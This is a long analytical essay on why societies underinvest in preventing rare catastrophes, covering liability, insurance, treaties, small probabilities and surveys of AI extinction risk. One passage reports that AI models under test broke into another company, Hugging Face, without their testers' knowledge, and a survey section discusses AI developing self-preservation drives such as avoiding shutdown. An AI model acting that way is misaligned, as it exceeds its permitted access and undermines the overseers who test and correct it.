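Safety rules for a laboratory or company that could cause a catastrophe resemble pollution limits, because a few organisations would pay for them and everyone would be safer. Wilson thought such rules usually needed a campaigner, politician or journalist to rouse the public, often after a scandal or disaster. A stockpile of masks is more like a public pension, because the public both pays for it and benefits, but mask manufacturers also gain and can lobby for it. Prevention may do better when someone can make money from it, and nobody does when a laboratory decides against a dangerous experiment.

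Governments sometimes protect large, unorganised groups. Wiener (2005), reviewing books on catastrophe by Richard Posner and Jared Diamond, cited the US Clean Air Act and the Montreal Protocol as examples. Either Olson's theory is wrong about these cases, or the policies served special interests. But smog and ozone loss built up gradually, unlike the sudden catastrophes that worry Wiener most.

### Victims who don't know who they are

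A danger that threatens everyone can still have a constituency if it has already hurt some people badly. A bereaved mother founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in California in 1980. Everyone on the road benefits when fewer people drive drunk, but the group needed to recruit only a small number of people who had lost someone and would work hard for little reward.

A future engineered pandemic has no affected families yet. If one happens in 2040, nobody can say today which families will lose a child, and many of the victims may not have been born yet. No family therefore has more reason than any other to spend time trying to prevent it.

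Future people also cannot argue about how much they count, whereas an industry would send lawyers to challenge a rough estimate of its own losses. In *Catastrophe*, Posner, an American judge, put the loss from human extinction at $600 trillion. According to Wiener's review, he got this figure by adding an arbitrary 6 billion future people to the 6 billion then alive and valuing each life at $50,000. At the $7 million per life that the US government used for health regulations, the lives of those already living would alone have been worth $42 quadrillion.

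Nuclear war is a partial exception, because survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades. Their organisation, Nihon Hidankyo, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024. In Britain, families bereaved by Covid-19 pressed for a public inquiry. So a smaller disaster can create a constituency for preventing a larger one, if people see the two as the same danger.

### Predictable and unpredictable deaths

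The organisations that create a rare danger may also have little reason to reduce it. *Underprotection of unpredictable statistical lives compared to predictable ones* (Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt, 2016) starts from the distinction between identified and statistical lives. A miner trapped underground is an identified life, while a safer road saves statistical lives, because nobody will ever know whom it saved. The paper then divides statistical lives into predictable ones, where someone can forecast the number of deaths fairly accurately, and unpredictable ones, where most likely nobody will die but an unlikely event could kill people.

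If avoidable infections in a group of hospitals kill about ten patients a year, the expected loss is the same as from a laboratory with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of releasing a virus that would kill 100,000 people. The hospitals pay compensation every year, and a manager who halves the infections can prove it by the next year. But someone who runs the laboratory for 30 years has only about a 0.3% chance of seeing a release. If she spends money to halve the risk, she will almost certainly have no visible result, and her laboratory will look wasteful beside one that spent less.

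Lipsitch and colleagues argue that agents usually take more care in cases like the hospitals', for two main reasons. First, low probabilities are hard to estimate, and common methods tend to underestimate them. Second, agents can have rational incentives to treat an unpredictable risk as less likely than it is. For example, if 1,000 deaths would already bankrupt the laboratory, it has no financial reason to care about the other 99,000. Some of these factors apply to individuals and governments as well as to businesses. Lipsitch and colleagues see no ethical reason to protect lives less when the risk to them is unpredictable.

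They also point out that deaths no single agent can predict may become predictable for society as a whole. If 1,000 laboratories each ran the same independent risk, the chance of at least one release in any given year would be about 9.5%. A regulator could expect roughly one a decade, although almost every director would retire without seeing one at her own laboratory. Lipsitch and colleagues regard the lack of protection as a market failure and propose that governments consider correcting it by changing regulations, making liability insurance compulsory or adopting other policies. An insurer that covered all 1,000 laboratories could also expect about one release a decade and could charge each laboratory for its share of the risk.

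This works less well for the rarest catastrophes. If only five laboratories could cause the release, it would happen about once in 2,000 years, and the regulator, like the directors, would probably have no record of one. Both would then have to rely on theory and near misses.

### Losses that nobody could pay

Wiener lists underdeterrence among the causes of neglect. For example, suppose a firm worth $500 billion has a technology that could cause a loss of $10 trillion. A safety measure would cut the chance of this by half a percentage point, which is worth $50 billion to society (0.5% × $10 trillion). But the firm can't lose more than it owns, so the measure is worth only $2.5 billion to its shareholders (0.5% × $500 billion). If the measure cost $10 billion, shareholders would have a financial reason to refuse it, even though it would be worth five times that to society.

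People who run such a firm have other reasons to be careful, presumably including not wanting to kill millions of people. They might also die themselves, but this adds little to their incentive. If the catastrophe would kill all 5,000 of the firm's staff, and each life is worth the $10 million that Jones uses, the measure would be worth another $250 million to them. That is small compared with $50 billion, because most of the loss would fall on people outside the firm.

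Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, since a court's judgment can't make anyone pay money they don't have. *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) proposed two remedies for gain-of-function research, which can make dangerous viruses spread more easily. Scientists who award grants judge projects mainly on merit and potential benefits, so a risky project can beat a safer one that is almost as promising. One remedy would add an independent estimate of each project's expected damage to its cost. Governments would increase research budgets to cover the charge, so scientists could do as much research as before but would have a reason to choose safer projects.

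The first remedy is to make laboratories strictly liable for accidents, so that they pay even if they weren't negligent, and to require them to buy insurance. Many universities insure themselves, which works for small accidents, but their assets may not cover the damage from a pandemic. Their financial planners may also never look closely at the risks of a particular project. An outside insurer would have to, because it could lose money by setting the premium too low. Scientists would also have a reason to find safer methods, since these would reduce the premium.

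However, insurers can't pay for the worst cases either. For *How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*, Pielke asked two leaders of reinsurance companies, which insure other insurers, whether they could cover gain-of-function research. They said yes, but only up to the point where a loss would threaten the insurers' existence. Pielke compares the $638 billion of capital in the whole reinsurance market in 2022 with an estimate of $16 trillion for the economic cost of Covid-19. The capital would have covered about 4% of that cost.

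Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore suggest capping liability and think a high enough cap would still make laboratories more careful. This is plausible for a university. If it has $1 billion in assets, a $100 billion cap would raise its financial stake in preventing a pandemic a hundredfold. But the invented firm already has $500 billion to lose. Even a cap of $638 billion would raise the value of its safety measure only from $2.5 billion to about $3.2 billion.

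Under the second remedy, a public body would estimate the expected damage and charge the firm for it in advance. If the firm had a 1% chance of causing the $10 trillion loss, it would pay $100 billion. Halving the risk would save it $50 billion, which is what the reduction is worth to society. The charge would work even if nobody could prove afterwards who caused the disaster, or if no court survived to hear the case. But it depends heavily on the estimated probability. At 0.1% the charge would be $10 billion, and assessors with none of their own money at stake could face political pressure to choose the lower figure.

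The US government had already found such estimates difficult. It commissioned a review of gain-of-function research from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which in 2015 gave tentative figures for the risk of accidents but none for deliberate misuse. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also warn that laboratories may stop reporting accidents and near misses if reporting costs them money, which would remove some of the best evidence of how large the risk is.

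*Addressing catastrophic risks* recommends choosing between liability, regulation and risk-based taxes case by case. Regulation has one clear advantage here, because an inspector can require a safety measure before an accident, even if the laboratory could not pay for the damage afterwards.

### Cooperation between countries

A country that pays to prevent a global catastrophe bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone, so governments face a version of Olson's problem too. In *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, the economist Scott Barrett (2013) argued that treaties can easily prevent a climate catastrophe if countries know exactly what threshold would trigger it and the benefits of avoiding it are high relative to the costs. When the net benefits are lower, treaties typically fail.

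An exact threshold matters because it can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose ten countries will each lose $30 billion unless together they spend $100 billion on prevention. If they agree to spend $10 billion each, none gains by cheating, because spending even slightly less would trigger the catastrophe.

Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from $50 billion to $150 billion. Within that range, each extra $1 billion reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. This is worth $3 billion to the ten countries together but only $300 million to the one that spends the money. The group would do best by spending $150 billion, but each country has a reason to spend nothing. If scientists narrowed the range to between $95 billion and $105 billion, each $1 billion spent within it would reduce the risk by ten percentage points. That would be worth $3 billion to the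 country that spent it, so no country would gain by cheating.

Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg found a similar pattern in laboratory games, where uncertainty about the threshold undermined cooperation. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Climate negotiations and approaching catastrophes* (2012) describes how incentives can lead countries that know the best collective target to propose a weaker one, pledge less than the weaker target requires, and then do less than they pledged.

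The two researchers later designed a game to resemble the Paris climate negotiations. Barrett told Columbia Magazine that nearly 200 countries would pledge to cut emissions in those negotiations. The game let players "name and shame" those who did too little. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, the shaming led to more ambitious pledges, but players mostly contributed fewer chips than they had promised. They gave barely more than they would have without it. Barrett thought countries wanted some assurance that others would contribute.

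Laboratory games leave out some ways of providing that assurance. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, so joining became more attractive as more countries joined. Hale (2018) argues in *Catalytic cooperation* that a critical mass of early movers can also change the costs and benefits for everyone else. If a few countries pay to develop a better vaccine, for example, the rest may find it cheap enough to buy. Countries could also give an international body the power to enforce an agreement, but historically they have given up sovereignty in this way only after suffering a catastrophe.

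Free riding between countries also explains less than it seems to. Shulman and Thornley counted only the American lives their proposed measures would save, and still concluded that the measures were worth the cost. If they are right, the United States would gain even if it paid for everything itself, so it has no reason to wait for other countries. Either domestic politics is preventing it from acting or their estimates are wrong. Free riding matters more when a single careless country could endanger all the others, because no government can then protect its people by acting alone.

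### People who act for absent victims

Even without victims to press for action, a government can respond to near misses and scientists' warnings. In 2012, research groups made strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. Scientists disagreed fiercely about whether this was worth the risk, and in October 2014 the US government paused funding for some such experiments. The White House linked the pause to recent safety lapses at federal laboratories, where staff had mishandled anthrax and bird flu and found forgotten vials of smallpox. The experiments had not caused a pandemic, and no group of victims had asked for the pause. The government lifted it in 2017 and set up a special review for such experiments.

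Officials can also start work without anyone lobbying them. Wiener mentions in his review that the White House budget office, which traditionally used cost-benefit analysis only to reject expensive rules, had begun sending agencies "prompt letters" urging them to adopt beneficial ones. He thought Posner was especially persuasive because people didn't expect a conservative judge, from a school of thought often wary of regulation, to call for more of it.

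Insurers encourage building owners to install sprinklers because insurers pay for fire damage. But before Covid-19 they had little reason to press for pandemic prevention, because they would have paid for so few of the losses. According to *Toward Livelihood Insurance*, virtually no one held pandemic insurance apart from the All England Club, which hosts Wimbledon.

All these representatives have to decide which catastrophe deserves their effort, and Wiener notes that the number of conceivable catastrophes grows as one considers less likely ones. The victims can't correct representatives who choose wrongly. If a scientist campaigns about the wrong danger on behalf of people in 2100, those people can't object, whereas members of a trade union can leave if it misjudges their interests.

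### The Welsh commissioner

Wales has gone further than most countries by giving future people an official representative. A 2015 law requires Welsh public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and a Future Generations Commissioner advises them and reviews their work. Public bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations, but they can decline if they have a good reason, and the commissioner can't overrule them.

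The best-known test was a plan for a new stretch of motorway near Newport, which Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, opposed. The inspector who led the public inquiry recommended building the road, but the Welsh First Minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it in 2019, citing its cost and the damage it would do to wetlands. Environmental groups had also campaigned against the road, so it is hard to tell how much difference Howe made. She did at least give ministers an official argument for a decision that annoyed many motorists.

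This is weak evidence about rare catastrophes, because people could already see what a motorway would do to a wetland. Covid-19 is a closer test, since the commissioner had been in office for about four years when the pandemic began. Britain's public inquiry later concluded that emergency planning by the UK government and the devolved administrations, including Wales's, had failed their citizens. Having a representative for future people evidently didn't ensure that Wales prepared for a pandemic. But it would be unfair to judge the commissioner's office by that failure, because the office is small, shared responsibility with many larger bodies and has no say over British policy on nuclear weapons.

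An office like this also depends on the politicians it is supposed to restrain. Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and gave it the right to comment on bills. When the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament didn't appoint another.

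## The case that low attention is reasonable

Someone can accept that people have these biases and still think rare catastrophes get about as much attention as they deserve, or too much when they are vivid. Money spent on one danger can't be spent on another, some disasters may be too unlikely to bother with, and people who predict disaster are often wrong. How far these arguments apply to AI depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is, and researchers disagree enormously about that.

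### Many catastrophes and one budget

Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, society should prevent any catastrophe whose prevention is worth more than it costs. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed that this rule can fail when the projects are very large, because paying for the first makes people poorer and the next sacrifice harder for them.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes are each certain to halve consumption at some future date. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption now and at that date. Welfare in each period equals minus one divided by consumption, so each further loss reduces welfare more than the one before.

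| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

When people face two identical catastrophes, the best choice is to prevent one and put up with the other. Preventing either one looks worthwhile by itself, because people would give up 40% of their consumption to prevent it and doing so costs only 35%. But once they have paid to prevent the first, they would give up only 33% of what they have left to prevent the second.

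Starting with the most worthwhile project doesn't always lead to the best plan. In an example with three catastrophes, the first is the best one to prevent if society can prevent only one, but the best plan overall is to prevent only the other two.

Martin and Pindyck also applied their method to seven real dangers, using figures they call rough. Preventing any one of them was worth more than it cost. With a moderate aversion to large losses, the best plan was to prevent a very deadly virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not earthquakes or a climate catastrophe. With a stronger aversion, the best plan added the climate catastrophe and dropped bioterrorism and storms. So a government that ignores a serious danger may have compared it with others and chosen correctly.

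But the argument only applies to projects that take a noticeable share of a society's income. Preventing all seven catastrophes would permanently cost about 16% of consumption. The measures that Shulman and Thornley propose would cost less than $400 billion, or about 0.14% of American output over a decade. Martin and Pindyck accept that the ordinary rule works for small projects, if there are not too many of them. In one of their examples, preventing each catastrophe is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, and it is best to stop after preventing 17. No government spends anywhere near that much on preventing rare catastrophes.

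Other dangers can even make preventing a particular one more worthwhile. In the two-catastrophe example, people would pay 40% of their consumption to prevent one catastrophe when the other is also coming, but only 33% if it were the only one. The other catastrophe will leave them poorer, so they have more reason to protect what remains.

The argument may work better for attention than for money. A parliament can pass only a few major laws a year, so a law on AI may displace one on pandemics even if the country could easily afford both. But this only justifies choosing carefully between catastrophes, not ranking them all below ordinary political business.

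### Chances too small to count

Another defence of low attention is that a sensible person ignores extremely unlikely events. In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. He was trying to solve a puzzle about a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected winnings, so their total is infinite, but nobody would pay much to play. If players ignore any chance below 1 in 1,000, only the first nine results count and the expected winnings are $9.

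The philosopher Bradley Monton defended a version of this rule in 2019, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. The rule protects people from being exploited by anyone who makes a threat with huge stakes. If a stranger threatens to kill a trillion people by magic unless you hand over your wallet, it seems reasonable to ignore him, even though a one in a billion chance that he can do it could make the expected loss large.

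But the rule creates an odd boundary. Suppose a government ignores any chance below 1 in 10,000. If a danger could kill all 8.2 billion people, the government would count about 820,000 expected deaths if the probability were just above this threshold, and none if it were just below. A slightly more accurate estimate of the probability could therefore move the danger from the top of the government's list of priorities to the bottom.

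The result can also depend on how someone divides up the danger. A 5% chance of an AI catastrophe might consist of 1,000 scenarios, each with a chance of 1 in 20,000. An official who applied the rule to each scenario separately would ignore them all. Adding up the chances first avoids this, but then someone has to decide which scenarios belong together. For example, a virus designed with the help of an AI system could count as an AI catastrophe or a pandemic.

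It is also unclear whether the rule applies to the probability of the catastrophe or to the amount by which a precaution reduces it. A programme that cuts a 10% risk to 9.999% changes the outcome in only 1 case in 100,000. If governments ignored changes that small, they could turn down thousands of cheap programmes that would together remove most of the risk.

Rejecting the rule of ignoring small chances also creates problems. In 2023 the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. It may rank a minuscule chance of something vastly better above something certain and very good. It may allow people to turn down an enormous possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Or it may rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. Ignoring small chances is therefore a respectable position,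 but it only justifies ignoring dangers that really are extremely unlikely.

### Alarms that failed

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. There were terrible famines in the following years, but nothing on that scale, and food production grew faster than the population. Ehrlich can't easily say that his warning prevented the disaster, as people who issue warnings sometimes do, because he had claimed that no emergency programme could prevent the famines.

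Some smaller warnings about AI have been false alarms. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people might misuse it. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. People who remember this have some reason to discount the next warning.

How much to discount a warning depends on the cost of the proposed precaution. Suppose one alarm in 20 is right, and the disaster would cost $100 billion. Heeding an alarm is then worth up to $5 billion on average, which justifies a $1 billion precaution but not a $10 billion one. A long list of false alarms can therefore justify refusing drastic measures, but not cheap ones. Any list of past warnings should also include those that came true, such as the September 2019 warning about a respiratory pandemic.

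A common reply is that nobody survives to record an extinction, so every generation that looks back will find that all previous predictions of extinction were wrong, however dangerous the past was. This reply doesn't apply to Ehrlich's forecast. The famine he predicted would have left billions of people alive to confirm that he was right, so the forecast's failure counts against the way he made it.

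Philosophers disagree about how far the reply works even for extinction. If the chance of human extinction since 1945 had been 1% a year, humanity would have had about a 45% chance of surviving 80 years. At 0.01% a year, it would have had about a 99% chance. Survival therefore seems to favour the lower figure by a factor of about 2.2. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2010 that we can't simply infer the risk from the record in this way, because observers only see histories they survived. They called the missing part of the record the "anthropic shadow".

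Thomas has argued against this. A well-known example is a prisoner who survives a firing squad of expert marksmen. He couldn't have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. The prisoner was alive before anyone fired, and people were alive before the nuclear age, so it seems reasonable to count our survival as evidence about that period. But a factor of 2.2 is weak evidence, and our survival so far is little guide to the risk from AI systems more capable than people, since nobody has yet lived alongside one.

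### What researchers estimate

These arguments are mostly about unlikely events, but many AI researchers don't think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely. AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest survey of these researchers four times since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the group published the latest results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. The survey asked how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the average was 18.3%.

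AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question and found that 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that 38% to 51% of researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least 10%, depending on the wording.

The group sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in leading venues, and about 10% replied. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. But even if everyone who didn't reply would have said 1%, the average would be nearly 3%. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because the companies now publish less in these venues. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that critics have underestimated the survey's robustness, partly because the group had described its methods too briefly.

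The wording of a survey question can greatly change researchers' forecasts about AI. Researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the survey question was about machines being able to take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. The two events should happen at roughly the same time, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

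Survey results also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard discussion of AI and extinction. Before the event, the median answer to almost the same question was between 40% and 60%. These people had chosen to attend, so they were probably more worried than most.

People who give the same number may also be talking about different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a 10% estimate made by over 270 experts for the MIT AI Risk Initiative, but that estimate covers any disaster with more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists individual researchers' estimates that depend on very different conditions.

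| Who | What they estimated | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | 10% (median) |
| Experts for the MIT AI Risk Initiative | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, without more safeguards | 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction within ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Extinction, with no stated deadline | About 50% |
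| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% (reported) |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists an even wider range of estimates by well-known figures, from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It lists Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, at 46%. In September 2026, Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". This sounds more urgent than 46% with no date, but there is no way to say by how much.

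People with a good record of predicting other events also disagree about the risk from AI. In a tournament on existential risks, domain experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record) estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile estimate was about 1 in a million and the 95th was 37%.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, superforecasters and the public for predictions about AI and then checks how accurate they are. Bloomberg, in an article published in Greek on Insider.gr, calls the institute's panels the best attempt at forecasting AI that it knows of. The article concludes that AI probably won't kill everyone, but that the odds that it will are still worryingly high.

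The panels have a mixed record on the speed of AI progress. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, participants predicted the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the best AI system would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours. The survey opened on 20 April, and on 8 May the testing organisation METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Progress that the experts expected to take more than eight months had mostly happened before the survey closed. This doesn't show that the experts also underestimate the chance of a catastrophe, but it is a reason not to be reassured by forecasts that assume slow progress.

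### Why the estimates differ so much

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with experience in AI, which found two broad camps. One sees future AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while the other expects advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
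| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% |

At least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that people generally overstate them. The two views are consistent, since someone who has heard many claims that the risk is 50% may put it at 2% and still want researchers to work on it.

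The least worried respondents also knew the least about research on AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as avoiding being switched off. Field suggests that explaining such ideas might change people's minds. But people who find the danger implausible may also know less about it because they have little reason to read about it. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a single fellowship programme.

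Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists mostly disagreed about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about current facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects defences to develop alongside each new threat, while Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance.

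This disagreement is hard to settle in advance because we may not find out whether people can recover from a serious failure of a very capable system until one happens. Current measurements may not answer that question, so the two sides can disagree about the probability even if they share the same values.

### Whether the numbers can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They noted that insurers can count past car accidents and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from well-tested physics. There are no past AI extinctions to count and no comparable theory of AI, so the estimates rest on personal judgement, which is what the surveys collect.

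A forecaster's good judgement on ordinary questions, such as elections, doesn't show that she can tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance. Suppose she says 1% on 100 unrelated questions when the true chance is always 0.01%. There is a 99% chance that none of the events will happen. But there would be a 37% chance of that even if 1% were right, so you couldn't tell from her record that she was exaggerating a hundredfold.

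Narayanan and Kapoor also think a democratic government must be able to justify burdensome restrictions to citizens who reasonably disagree. An estimate based on one group of experts' intuition may not be enough to do that.

Some researchers who put a number on the risk from AI admit that they have no reliable way to estimate it. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, on the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. He said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", but that 10% was not unreasonable. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims need to be falsifiable. In the same article, the biologist and computer scientist Eric Xing says that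 making a virus takes the right sequence, temperature and order of steps, so an AI system that designed one would probably fail to produce it.

Agreement between estimates doesn't make them reliable either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. The models probably learned from many of the same texts, including reports of earlier surveys, so their answers are not independent. Researchers who read each other's estimates could converge for the same reason.

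In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor offer an alternative to the view that AI will soon escape human control. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. A laboratory can improve an AI model quickly, but hospitals, banks and power companies need much longer to adopt it safely. That delay gives people time to find problems and build controls. They favour resilience, through measures such as better cyber defences that would help whether or not the worst predictions are right. They oppose drastic attempts to restrict who can build AI, partly because these could concentrate power.

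This argument supports a different kind of attention, and it doesn't imply that governments should do little. It also assumes that harm comes from widespread use. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, without the knowledge of the researchers who were testing them. Slow adoption by hospitals doesn't protect against a system that causes harm while its developer is still testing it. However, people noticed this break-in and survived it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to learn from incidents like this.

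A probability can also be unreliable without being low. Suppose an official thinks the pessimists and the sceptics are equally likely to be right. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% according to the pessimists and 0.01% according to the sceptics, her overall estimate should be about 5%. She may have little confidence in that figure, but a government that refuses to use any figure still has to decide how much to spend on reducing the danger. If it spends nothing, it acts as though the danger were negligible or nothing could reduce it.

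Researchers who disagree about the probability may still agree on some policies. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

### Testing Jones's calculation

Jones values removing a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, based on $10 million per life. His calculation counters the view that the chance is too low to matter. Someone who thinks the median researcher exaggerates the risk tenfold could still find that removing it is worth more than a year's output.

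The $10 million figure comes from government policies that deal with much smaller risks. It can't be applied to ever larger risks, because removing a 10% risk would then be worth $1 million per person, which most people couldn't pay. A sum of $100,000 spread over ten or twenty years is more believable. Halving the value of a life would reduce that sum to $50,000, which is still a lot of money.

The larger problem is that $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, and nobody knows how much of that risk spending can remove. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part, or 0.25 percentage points. In his March 2025 draft, Jones concludes that the best policy would be to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade.

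That conclusion doesn't follow from these assumptions. Spending 15.8% of output for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and, according to the draft, reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $33,000. Even the first 1% of a year's output would cost $850 per person for a benefit of about $350.

The discrepancy seems to come from the units, because the model counts ten years of sacrifice as one. With this corrected, the best amount to spend in the main case is nothing. Any spending would be worthwhile only if the risk were about 2.5% or more. At a risk of 10%, the best amount would be 15.8%, the same as Jones recommends at 1%.

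Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of output a year, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, usually because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. The correction would raise that share.

This weakens Jones's argument for very large budgets, but his assumptions may be too pessimistic about smaller ones. In his main case, spending $400 billion would cut the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume that a similar sum would cut it by 0.1 points, or 20 times as much. Their measures also cover nuclear war and pandemics, and they start from a higher risk, so the figures should differ somewhat. But neither figure comes from data, and a programme can be worth its cost under one but not the other.

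The first measures may also be unusually cheap for the risk they remove. Jones assumes that spending each year's worth of output halves the remaining removable risk, which doesn't allow for the possibility that a few inexpensive steps achieve most of the reduction. If independent testing of new models cost $1 billion and cut the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, it would save 3,300 American lives in expectation, worth $33 billion. Someone could therefore reject a budget of 15.8% of output and still want to spend far more on testing.

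People may also accept some danger because they expect AI to help them. In an earlier paper, Jones found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI lowers death rates, for instance by curing diseases. *‘The AI Dilemma’* extends that work and allows for economic growth from sources other than AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks. Either way, the benefits are a reason to build AI, but they don't justify skipping affordable precautions unless those precautions would cause long delays.

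Even a strong sceptic might support some spending on this basis. LeCun puts the chance of catastrophe below 0.01%. If it were exactly 0.01%, eliminating the risk would be worth $1,000 per person, or $330 billion across the United States. A programme that removed a tenth of the risk would be worth $33 billion. If the chance were one in a million, the same programme would be worth $330 million.

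## Does the public disbelieve AI warnings or give them low priority?

The psychological explanations for neglect predict different answers to polls about AI. If people ignore the warnings because they can't recall an AI catastrophe, most of them should doubt that the danger is real, and a serious accident should change many minds. If they ignore dangers that seem very improbable, most of those who give AI low priority should think a catastrophe is very unlikely. If they are insensitive to scope, they may accept that AI could kill everyone but consider this about as important as a much smaller harm, such as job losses.

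The prediction about availability is the least definite. In a 2025 review that applied research on human biases to AI, Davies and Roy-Stang say they think availability could raise or lower concern. Someone who has just watched a film about killer robots may find AI more frightening, while someone who keeps hearing companies call their products safe may find it less so. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest studies that could check for such effects but didn't run any. Since availability could explain either high or low concern, a better test is whether concern changes when people get new examples.

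### Three measures of concern

American pollsters have measured concern about an AI catastrophe in at least three ways. Some name the danger and ask whether it is real. *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of this type. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of AI risk, asks people to list possible causes of extinction and doesn't mention AI. Others ask how AI compares with other political issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports one such poll for the American magazine The Argument, and Pew Research Center (2026) ran another before the midterm elections.

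| Pollster | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | 3,526 registered voters | Could AI get out of control and risk the future of humankind? | 62% said yes |
| Existential Risk Observatory, latest survey | 300 US adults recruited online | Which three events could cause human extinction within 100 years? | 24% listed AI |
| The Argument, May and June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% said it was likely |
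| The Argument, same survey | The same voters | What are your top two issues? | 6% named AI |
| Pew Research Center, 2026 | Registered voters | How important is each of 16 issues to your vote? | 44% called AI very important, and 84% the economy |

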